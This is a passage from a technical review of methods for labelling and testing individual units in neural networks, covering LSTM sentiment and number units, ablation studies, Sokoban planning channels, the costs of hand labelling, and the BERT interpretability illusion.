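Sietzen and colleagues prepared synthetic images for 5,808 neurons, but Perturber can't show thousands of live maps at once, so the user chooses from menus of ready-made groups of one to about 70 neurons. Many of these groups come from the Circuits project, whose researchers had sorted neurons into families with a recognisable meaning. Sietzen and colleagues added groups related to dogs, cats, race cars and fire engines, which they found with another visual tool, Summit.

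Most of the labelling was therefore complete before the user moved a slider. Perturber is good for testing whether a neuron in the dog group really responds to dogs, but the user will probably miss a neuron outside the groups that responds strongly to the same change. The researchers acknowledge that finding the neurons a given change affects can take a long time. A program could instead rank all the neurons by how much each slider changes them, as Tsuji and colleagues later ranked neurons by their response to typos, though the user would still have to interpret the top-ranked neurons.

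Five machine learning researchers, three of whom co-wrote the paper, tried the tool. Most of their insights came from watching the predictions rather than the neurons. Several noticed that a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool it, seemed unusually sensitive to the background and to rotation.

Sietzen and colleagues tested the users' observations on a different network, ResNet50. On photographs with misleading backgrounds, the attack-resistant version was right 12.3 percent of the time and the standard version 22.3 percent, while guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time. When they rotated four rendered objects, the resistant version's predictions fluctuated more than the standard version's for three of them. The follow-up tested observations about predictions on new data, but it did not test any neuron's label.

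### Tools of 2025 and 2026

State-space models such as Mamba have revived the idea of carrying a state from one step to the next, but no recent tool seems to let users inspect their single units as LSTMVis did for LSTM cells. Existing tools mostly show something closer to attention. *Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) describes one for a network that reads an image as a sequence of small patches. The tool shows how strongly each patch draws on the others, often averaged over 1,000 test images.

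Its users noticed that patches in the same row or column often had similar patterns, and suspected that the reading order caused this. The researchers retrained the network with three other orders, including a diagonal and a spiral, and the patterns followed the new order each time. This is a much stronger test than finding more examples of the pattern, but it requires retraining and doesn't show what a single number in the state represents. The *Granite 4.0 Mamba-2 Interpretability Tool* also computes attention-like links for an IBM language model with 28 Mamba-2 layers and four transformer layers.

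For other language models, tools now mostly display features extracted by a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, instead of the original units. According to *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the website Neuronpedia lets users test a feature on text they type and use features to steer the model's output. Neither LSTMVis nor RNNVis was built to let users alter both the text and the model in one place.

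*ConceptViz* (2025) describes a tool that starts from a concept rather than from a feature. The user types a concept, the software looks for features whose written explanations are similar to it, and the user amplifies or suppresses a feature to check the match. The search requires explanations that have already been written, and their quality limits its results.

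## Controlled sentences and switched-off units, from 2017

By 2017, researchers had several ways to label a unit but had rarely tested the labels. Several groups then began testing them by writing sentences that would distinguish one label from another, and by switching units off or holding them at a chosen value.

### A sentiment unit in Amazon reviews

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The network, a variant of the LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units, predicts the next byte, which in English text is nearly always the next character. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

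The researchers wanted to know whether the network's memory was a good summary of a text. They ran reviews through the network, took the 4,096 numbers in its final cell state, and trained a simple linear classifier on them to separate positive reviews from negative ones. They weren't looking for a particular unit, but when they checked which units the classifier relied on, they found that it relied on one much more than the others.

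On IMDB film reviews, this unit's final values form two clearly separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88 percent. Radford and colleagues took this to mean that almost everything the network retains about sentiment is in this one unit.

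The label came from annotated reviews, so nobody had to spot a pattern in coloured text. It also had an accuracy figure, unlike the label Karpathy and colleagues gave their quotation cell.

They then had the network write reviews while they held the unit at 1 or −1 at every step. The samples praise the product when the unit is at 1 and mostly complain when it is at −1, though some of the complaints also contain positive sentences. Radford and colleagues suggest these positive sentences may reflect the training data, which has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed a handful of random samples and didn't score a larger set, so the experiment shows that the unit influences the text but not how reliably it does so.

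### What a classifier can do without it

The gain from adding 4,095 units to the sentiment unit may be small because the other units contain little about sentiment, or because they repeat the information in the sentiment unit. To distinguish between these explanations, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, deleted the sentiment unit from the classifier's input and retrained the classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent on four sets of reviews.

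| Units available | Stanford film phrases | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowered scores by at most 0.7 points and slightly raised them on one dataset. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets beat the sentiment unit on the Stanford phrases. They concluded that a meaningful amount of sentiment information lies outside the unit, which seems right. But it takes about a hundred ordinary units to match this one, so it is still very unusual.

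The sentiment unit stayed in place whenever the network ran in this experiment. At every character it fed into the gates of all the other units, so some of what they contain may be copied from it. The deletion therefore tests whether the final state holds the information more than once, not whether the network needs the unit to predict text.

In another test that bears on the label, Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review, positive or negative. With the final state as input, accuracy on the Stanford phrases fell from 91.76 to 52.17 percent, close to chance. With "Terrible" it fell to 72.16 percent. One extra word hardly changed accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten copies of "Wonderful" lowered it to 50.30 percent. When they used the average state over the whole review instead of the final one, the added words barely changed accuracy.

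These figures come from classifiers that use all the units, so they don't isolate the sentiment unit's contribution. But they are consistent with Radford and colleagues' remark that the unit estimates the *local* sentiment of a review as the network reads it. "Sentiment of the last few sentences" is probably a better label for the unit than "sentiment of the review".

### Agreement across an intervening noun

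In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. To predict "greets", a network must store the subject's number (singular or plural) and ignore the other noun's. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for the units that do this in a word-level LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia.

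The test sentences were built from seven templates and short lists of words. The simplest template is "the boy greets the guy", and others put one or two adverbs, a name or a second noun between subject and verb. The number of any second noun varied separately from the subject's, which gives four conditions of 600 sentences each. The network scored a point whenever it gave the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

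They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and ran the tests again. Only two units had a large effect. This table shows accuracy for one template, with a dash where ablation lowered it by less than 10 percent:

| Sentence begins | Full network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
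| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |

Unit 988 matters only when the subject is singular, and unit 776 only when it is plural. Adding an adverb before the verb gave a similar result. Switching off unit 988 lowered accuracy from 91.2 to 54.0 percent, and switching off unit 776 lowered it from 99.2 to 63.7 percent.

Lakretz and colleagues needed the constructed sentences to find the singular unit. They also tested the network on a standard set of sentences from real text, where the full network scored 93.9 percent. Removing the plural unit lowered this to 75.3 percent, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect.

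### One minimal pair, word by word

"The boy near the cars" and "the boys near the cars" differ only in the number of the subject. The table shows how an idealised version of the singular unit processes each one, based on the gate behaviour that Lakretz and colleagues describe. The idealised unit stores −1 for a singular subject because the real unit also uses a negative number.

| Word | f | i | o | Memory, "boy" | Memory, "boys" |
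|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy / boys | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The forget gate clears the memory at the subject, and the input gate opens there only if the noun is singular. The memory then stays the same until the verb. The output gate opens at "cars", where the network predicts the verb. The unit's hidden state there is −tanh(1), about −0.76, for "boy" and 0 for "boys".

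Suppose the unit's output weight is −2 for "greets" and +2 for "greet". With "boy", the unit adds 1.52 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 1.52 from the score of "greet", which multiplies the odds of "greets" over "greet" by about 21. If the other units, influenced by "cars", make "greet" four times as likely as "greets", the full network still gives odds of about 5 to 1 for "greets". Without the singular unit, the odds are 4 to 1 for "greet".

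With "boys", the unit is already at 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing. This is why the damage from ablation depends on the subject. The weights and odds are invented. In the real network, the other units don't favour the wrong verb so consistently, since accuracy fell to around 50 percent rather than to zero.

The measured gates come close to this pattern, except that the input gate doesn't close completely at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun determines the number.

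Replacing "cars" with "car" doesn't change the idealised memory, because the input gate is closed at that word. This rules out the label "number of the latest noun", but "number of the first noun in the sentence" remains possible because all seven templates begin with the subject. A sentence such as "near the cars the boy greets the guy" would distinguish that label from "number of the subject".

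### The unit behind the gates

Lakretz and colleagues had other evidence that the network follows grammar here. They trained a regression to predict, from the hidden state, how many phrases were still open at each word, and looked at the units with the largest weights. The activation of one of these, unit 1150, rises between the subject and its verb and drops immediately after the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between.

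They then read the weights that connect unit 1150 to the two number units. Compared with the weights from other units, those to the forget gates are more positive by 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations, and those to the input gates are more negative by 16.2 and 7.2. While unit 1150 is high, it pushes the number units to keep their stored value and block new input. This favours "number of the subject" over "number of the first noun", because a unit that tracks the subject and verb controls the storage. The weights also link labelled units into a mechanism, which Karpathy could only guess at for his Wikipedia link unit.

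The mechanism covers only part of how the network handles number. Ablating any single unit did little harm on "the boy greets the guy", although the network obviously uses the subject's number there. Lakretz and colleagues found ten more units that carry the number of the latest noun, whether or not it is the subject. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences, significantly more than removing random sets of ten, which showed that single ablations had done little harm because the units duplicate one another.

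They report replicating the key findings in networks with other random starting weights and settings. Chien and colleagues later estimated the time scale of both number units at about three words, which makes sense given how the gates work. A number unit can hold its value until the verb appears, but a new subject overwrites it.

### Changing the tense of a translation

Lakretz and colleagues knew which property they wanted to find, whereas Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, first searched for units that matter and then examined what those units respond to. They trained 18 LSTM networks on United Nations documents, three to translate English into each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and three to reproduce the English.

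They reasoned that different networks would learn many of the same useful properties, so a unit with a close match in another network is probably important. One of their four rankings scores unit $i$ of network $m$ by its best match anywhere else:

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left| \rho\left(x_i^m, x_j^{m'}\right) \right|$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the activations of two units over the same words. To check the ranking, the researchers set 50 of an English–Spanish network's 500 top-layer units to zero. Removing the 50 highest-ranked units lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, by 15 to 20 points, while removing the 50 lowest-ranked units lowered it by 2 to 3 points.

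Many of the top units follow a word's position in the sentence. Others respond to parentheses, month names or verb tense. One responds to numbers, but only at the start of a sentence, as in a numbered list. Bau and colleagues point out that it would be hard to think of looking for such a unit in advance.

The tense unit in an English–Arabic network is positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones. It is also negative on "held", so it doesn't depend entirely on "-ed" endings, but it is weakly positive on nouns such as "videos", presumably because they end in "-s" like "recalls". The best-matching units in the networks that only copy English, a task that doesn't require identifying a verb's tense, had much weaker correlations with this unit.

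Bau and colleagues then tried to change translations by altering units. They ran the English sentence through the first half of the network and replaced a unit's activation at one word, using a value computed from its averages for the old and new property. Then they let the network finish the translation. A trial succeeded if the matching Spanish word had the new property. These are their best results:

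| Change | Units altered | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Singular or plural | 5 | 37% |
| Masculine or feminine | 5 | 21% |

Altering the unit to turn present into past left only 8 percent of the verbs in the present. In 42 percent of cases, the matching Spanish had no tensed word. The unit therefore affects tense in nearly every sentence, but altering it often removes the tense instead of switching it. At the best setting for tense, the changes lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points.

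Bau and colleagues suggest that number and gender are harder to control because they are spread over more units. That may be part of the reason, but altering more than five units didn't help. Gender is also hard to change because most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the network has to produce a different word. In one example, the feminine "partes" for "parties" became the masculine "partidos", which usually means political parties or sports matches.

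### Do selective units matter more?

The sentiment, number and tense units all respond to one recognisable property, and each influences the output. It is tempting to conclude that units with a clear label are generally the important ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a version of this in three networks that classify images. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

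$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

The first mean is the unit's average activation on its preferred class, and the second is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on all other classes has a selectivity of 0.8.

Morcos and colleagues switched off units and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. In one for small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although most of this effect came from the early layers. They warned that analysing highly selective units might be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity only for whole classes, and that the result might not extend to features. A quotation cell or a number unit is selective for a feature, and none of their networks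 was recurrent.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the damage to particular classes. When they ablated a unit that responds to beds in a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the loss in overall accuracy, but found it a good guide to the loss on the worst-affected class. Similarly, removing the singular unit in the agreement study hardly affects performance on mixed text but severely reduces it on phrases like "the boy near the cars".

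Two years later, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that ablation can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, because training had already adapted the rest of the network to them. They added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalizes selectivity. In one image network, cutting average selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 percent. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2 percent, while increasing it made every network perform worse.

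The results are compatible. An image network can work without selective units, but one that has them may depend on them for certain inputs. Being easy to label is therefore poor evidence that a unit is important, and each labelled unit needs its own test on inputs where its label implies it should matter.

### Ninety-six channels of a Sokoban player

The most thorough recent application of these methods to a recurrent network is a study of one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The network has three LSTM layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board, all computed with the same weights, so one label applies to the whole grid.

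Earlier studies had trained probes, which are classifiers that combine many units to predict a property. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that the network represents moves up to about 50 steps ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues altered the plans they found in such an agent and confirmed that this affects its behaviour.

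Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went back to single channels and inspected all 96 by hand:

| Label | Channels |
|---|---|
| A box will move from this square in a certain direction | 20 |
| The player will move from this square in a certain direction | 10 |
| A mixture of several directions | 29 |
| The player's next move | 8 |
| Position of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
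| No label | 21 |

They call the 59 channels in the first three rows path channels. To test whether these store the plan, they erased only what a channel had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute the rest from the previous picture of the board. This keeps the activations closer to normal than setting them to zero would. Erasing the carried-over information from the path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because doing the same to a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3 percent.

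Taufeeque and colleagues also used the labels to force different moves. If a channel means "a box will move right from here", raising or lowering it should change what the player does. Over 10,000 moves, editing the box channels produced an alternative move 86.3 percent of the time, against 82.5 percent for the earlier probes. For the player channels, the figure was 53.2 percent, against 20.7 percent for the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure for the player channels to moves in which the player is pushing a box, because these channels have no influence then. They think the probes did worse because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

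The boundary between labelled and unlabelled channels is less clear. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the moves that followed. The average correlation was 0.66 for the box channels, 0.48 for the mixtures and 0.40 for the unlabelled channels. For the unlabelled channels, it was only 0.16 when the researchers used only the board, so these channels also seem to contain information about future moves. Some of the individual descriptions are tentative, such as "some box-left-moves?"

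The LSTM mechanism that stores information in the number units hardly matters in this network. When the researchers replaced the forget gates with their average values, performance fell by less than 3 percent. Doing the same to the cell state at the start of each move reduced it by 21 percent, and doing it to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any puzzle. The plan passes from step to step mainly through the hidden state. Someone who had coloured only the cell state, as Karpathy and colleagues did, might still have seen the plan, because the cell state and hidden state look similar here, but would have been wrong about how the network carries it forward.

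Once the researchers had labelled the channels, they could interpret the weights between them. Some weights copy a planned move to the next square, which extends a path forwards from a box or backwards from a target. On boards much larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training, the path faded before it was complete. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the path by 1.2, the network solved a 40-by-40 puzzle it had failed before.

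They also trained the same design four more times and used a program to label the channels in those networks. The program labelled a channel if that channel predicted a certain type of move almost perfectly (a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All four networks had similar numbers of box and player channels. On the original network, the program's labels for these channels agreed only moderately with the hand labels. The F1 score, which penalises both missed channels and false matches, was 73.7 percent. The program could only look for types of channel that people had already identified in the first network.

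### Switching off units in newer language models

Results for modern recurrent language models depend on what counts as a unit. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) examines the units in Mamba models that respond most strongly to the marker at the start of a text. In Mamba-1, the most active channels carry the effect on predictions. In Mamba-2, which groups its channels into heads, this match between activity and effect no longer holds. Ablating the most active heads, about 5 percent of the total in a model with 2.7 billion parameters, has a large effect, but the paper concludes that they are only one of the sets of heads that can account for the behaviour.

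Results from non-recurrent language models are also mixed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), scaling a single neuron changed the model's top answer from a state's capital to the state itself in most examples. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating a unit that separates grammatical words from content words changed the loss by less than 0.001. The paper attributes this to copies of the same information in many units, and recommends removing the shared direction from all of them at once. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) cites the number-unit study as an example of analysing individual neurons, and warns that such analysis won't reveal much if a network stores information in directions that don't line up with single units.

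## Why labelling units by hand does not scale

Taufeeque and colleagues could inspect every channel of their Sokoban player because it had only 96. Labelling a larger network by hand takes many more hours. Hand labels also contain errors that more time wouldn't remove, because people disagree about what they see and the examples they read can lead them to the wrong label.

### Five minutes per unit

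Suppose it takes five minutes to read one unit's activations and write a label. The totals below scale with this assumption.

| Units to label | Number | Hours | Time for one full-time person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells of an LSTM with three layers of 512 | 1,536 | 128 | 3 weeks |
| Feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 25,600 | 12 years |
| Features extracted from GPT-2 | 1.5 million | 125,000 | 60 years |

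The LSTM is an illustrative example with about twice as many cells as the best *War and Peace* network of Karpathy and colleagues. GPT-2 XL is a 2019 language model whose feed-forward neurons process each position in the text separately. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) count 48 layers of 6,400 such neurons and call describing them by hand "extremely labour intensive". The features in the last row come from sparse autoencoders. EleutherAI, a research group, says these features present "an intractable problem of scale" to human labellers.

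Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked faster than this in *Softmax Linear Units*, spending one to two minutes on each of 660 neurons from language models, but they only decided whether a neuron seemed to have a meaning. The evaluator skimmed about 20 passages with the activations highlighted, and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. At that speed, one person would still need two and a half to five years to get through GPT-2 XL. The researchers warn that verifying a label can take far longer, and cite a team that devoted two papers to a handful of curve-detecting neurons in an image network.

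Checking labels thoroughly is also expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three crowd workers check one label against every image in a dataset would cost about $600. A later version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), reports that each worker is paid $0.004 per image and takes about one second. At that rate, $600 pays for 150,000 judgements, or about 42 hours of work. Checking one label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL at $600 each would cost $184 million, and reading a passage probably takes longer than looking at an image.

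Checking a sample of images is much cheaper. The researchers used an image-recognition model to estimate how likely each image was to contain the concept, then sampled more heavily from images where both this estimate and the neuron's activation were high. With 180 images and three workers, a label costs about $2 to check, and the estimated correlation between label and activation is off by 20 to 25 percent on average. Checking labels for the neurons in GPT-2 XL this way would still cost around $660,000.

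Anyone who retrains the network has to label its units again. Training begins from random weights and the order of the units is arbitrary, so cell 34 in one network does not correspond to cell 34 in the next. Lakretz and colleagues found number units in several networks, but had to search each network separately. A program can match units across networks by correlation, as Bau and colleagues did, but a unit may have no close match whose label can be reused.

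### What a shortlist leaves out

The usual way to save time is to look at fewer units. According to Sajjad and colleagues, researchers have shortlisted units that are often saturated (close to the end of their range) or that have especially high or low variance, and have skipped units that are always at zero.

Each rule favours certain types of unit. A unit that is 1 for a fraction $p$ of the text and 0 for the rest has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 if the unit is on half the time but only about 0.01 if it is on for 1 percent of the text, as a bracket cell might be in a novel. A shortlist of high-variance units would therefore probably omit the bracket cell, even if it tracks brackets exactly. A shortlist of saturated units favours switches such as the quotation cell over gradual counters such as the line-length cell.

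A shortlist also makes it hard to estimate how many units are interpretable, because the estimate depends on the rule used to choose the units. A random sample avoids this problem, but it will usually miss a rare unit that matters. A random sample of 50 cells from an LSTM with 1,536 has about a 3 percent chance of including any particular cell.

### Five limits, of which one is labour

In their survey of methods for analysing neurons, Sajjad and colleagues list five limits of visualisation, their term for displaying a unit's activations and working out its role by eye:

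- The results are qualitative and subjective.
- The human effort is too great to cover a whole network.
- Units with different roles in different contexts are hard to interpret.
- It is a poor way to find groups of units that represent something together.
- Some units show no pattern that a person can see.

Only the second of these is mainly about labour. More readers could cover more units, but they would still have to examine them one at a time and decide what counts as a pattern.

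The survey also compares visualisation with other methods. These are some of its ratings:

| Method | Scalability | Needs a person | Needs annotated data | Connected to the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualisation, as by Karpathy and colleagues | low | yes | no | no |
| Reading top contexts, as by Kádár and colleagues | low | yes | no | no |
| Matching units across networks, as by Bau and colleagues | high | yes | no | no |
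| Ablation, as by Lakretz and colleagues | medium | no | no | yes |
| Linear classifiers trained on activations | high | no | yes | no |

These ratings are coarse. Matching units across networks scales well because a program does the ranking, but a person still has to name the top-ranked units. Linear classifiers avoid the naming step only because someone has already annotated the text with the concept. Visualisation has an advantage over these classifiers because it needs neither annotated text nor a list of concepts.

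### Two people, two verdicts

People choose to write about units that stand out, and Karpathy's figure of 5 percent probably reflects this. Elhage and colleagues avoided this bias by drawing neurons at random when they compared ordinary language models with a modified design meant to make neurons easier to interpret. The evaluators didn't know which model a neuron came from. About 35 percent of the neurons in ordinary models seemed interpretable, but this figure isn't directly comparable with Karpathy's because the networks and standards differ.

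The evaluators also applied different standards. One judged about 20 percent of the ordinary neurons interpretable, and the other two about 40 percent. The stricter evaluator was less willing to ignore weak activations. Averaging the three results gives a more stable number but doesn't resolve whether weak activations should count.

People also make plain mistakes. When Oikarinen and colleagues asked crowd workers whether images showed clear concepts such as lizards, about 13 percent of the answers disagreed with the dataset's own labels, although a few of those labels are themselves wrong. When a concept is rare, this error rate produces far more false marks than correct ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images contain a lizard. One worker would correctly mark 87 of them, but would also mark 1,287 images without a lizard. A majority vote of three workers whose errors are independent would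 still produce about 458 false marks and 95 correct ones.

Adding workers helps average out careless errors, but it helps less when labels require expertise. *Beyond Top Activations* notes that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over accurate ones that require specialist knowledge. Lee and colleagues thought that judging descriptions of language-model neurons was too complex for crowd workers, so five of the team did it themselves.

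Labels can also change as people pass them on. Karpathy and colleagues described a cell that counts characters since the last newline. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema's *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) describes it as a cell that tracks the length of the sentence. Sajjad and colleagues describe neurons that track a word's position in the input sentence. But a line in *War and Peace* ends after about 70 characters whether or not the sentence does. If the original label is right, the cell should reset twice in the middle of a sentence that runs over three lines, which it should not do under the later descriptions.

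### Neuron 221

The strongest evidence against labels based on top-activating examples comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021). They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT without training it further. The sentences came from questions posted on Quora, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

BERT places a special marker at the start of each input. In the final layer, the marker's position holds 768 numbers, which people often use as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences from each source that gave it the highest values.

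The top sentences for neuron 221 seem to support a clear label in each dataset, but the three labels are unrelated. On Quora, the sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton, so anyone who had seen only these would have called it a song neuron. In the question-answering passages, they began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases.

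To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for patterns in each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew the source of each set, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. The study covered 25 neurons, 33 random directions (mixtures of all 768 numbers with random weights) and 29 sets of random sentences.

| Ten sentences shown | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
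|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Agreement was therefore high for neurons, at 92 percent. But the table only records whether both annotators found a pattern, not whether they found the same one. Some annotators also found patterns much more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

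The top sentences mostly did resemble each other, but it would be a mistake to assume that the patterns they shared describe the neuron in general. Across the four sources, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of the 768-dimensional space, and within a region, sentences with similar content lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share a topic, whatever the direction represents. In another source, the furthest sentences belong to a different cluster with a different topic.

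Unusual sentences make this worse. Among the Quora questions, one about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1 percent furthest from the rest filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. The illusion remained when the researchers excluded these outliers, so they explain only part of it.

Some relationships held more widely. In any one source, the frequency of about a quarter of common words rose or fell steadily along a given neuron. This happened in all four sources for 1.9 percent of word-neuron pairs. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the relationships visible in one source were not visible in all four.

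### What more examples can and can't fix

An obvious remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes its top examples from a large collection of many smaller datasets, and reports that each set of examples draws on at least two of them. It also concentrates on neurons that predict a particular next token, whose role should change less with the context. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest values in only one kind of text.

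Even when the text is varied, reading only a unit's top examples can show that strong activations fit the label, but not that everything fitting the label activates the unit. If an image neuron responds only to dalmatians, for example, the label "animal" fits all of its top examples, even though most animals don't activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore compare the label with activations across the whole dataset.

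The coloured texts of Karpathy and colleagues are less vulnerable to both problems. They show low values as well as high ones, so a quotation that failed to activate the quotation cell would be visible. They also show the cell's activity on the kind of text the network was trained on. The LSTM was trained only on *War and Peace*, whereas BERT had to handle all four sources. The quotation label might fail on a newspaper, but it would still hold for the novel.

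The sentiment unit, which carried over from product reviews to film reviews, is a better comparison with BERT. On text that isn't a review, such as Linux code or a legal contract, "sentiment" could be only one of its meanings.

### Random mixtures of units

The random directions in the BERT study follow an older experiment. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know whether single units are special at all. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of activations in one layer for image $x$. For a single unit $i$, they looked for the images with the highest

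$$\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

where $e_i$ is a list with a 1 at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so the expression is just the activation of that unit. They then replaced $e_i$ with a random list $v$, which gives a random weighted sum of all the units.

In a network for handwritten digits, the images that most activated one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those that most activated one random mixture of units shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, a network for photographs, the top images for random mixtures were about as coherent as those for single units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning probably lies in the layer as a whole rather than in its individual units.

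They judged the images by eye, printed only a few rows, and did not count how often a random mixture was readable. The blind annotations of BERT provide such a count, and the rates were nearly equal, at 82 percent for random directions and 80 percent for neurons.

Whether this applies to LSTM cells depends partly on the mathematics of the layer. Elhage and colleagues distinguish between layers whose units have a special status and layers whose units don't. If only matrix multiplications and additions surround a layer, its units have no special status, because one can multiply the activations by any invertible matrix $M$ and undo this afterwards with $M^{-1}$. This changes the meaning of every unit but leaves the output the same. If the network applies a function such as tanh to each unit separately, mixing the units changes the result.

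In an LSTM, the gates and tanh act on each cell separately. This is less true of the final-layer numbers in BERT, which may explain why neurons there did no better than random directions. But AlexNet also applies a function to each unit separately, and random mixtures of its units were still readable.

A whole coloured passage is probably a stricter test than a row of top examples. In a random mixture of 700 cells whose squared weights add up to 1, a typical weight is about 0.04. When the quotation cell switches from −1 to +1, the mixture changes by only about 0.08, which changes in the other cells would usually hide. A random mixture is therefore unlikely to produce a solid block of colour between quotation marks. Karpathy and colleagues could have checked this by colouring the same passages with a few random mixtures.

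Newer evidence also suggests that single units can be a useful basis for analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Szegedy and colleagues' result therefore mainly shows that readable top examples are weak evidence, since almost any direction has them.

### Units with more than one meaning

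Some units have no single correct label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who saw only the citations would write a label that fit those examples but missed the neuron's other responses.

One explanation is that networks represent more properties than they have units. Elhage and colleagues call this the superposition hypothesis. In this made-up example, two units store three properties:

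| Text contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A citation | 1 | 0 |
| Dialogue | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Korean | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect dialogue, a later layer can compute −0.5 times unit 1 plus 0.87 times unit 2. This sum is about 1 for dialogue and −0.5 for each of the other two properties, so a threshold at 0 separates them. Other weighted sums detect the other properties in the same way. If all three occur together, both units are 0 and the information is lost, but this matters little if it rarely happens.

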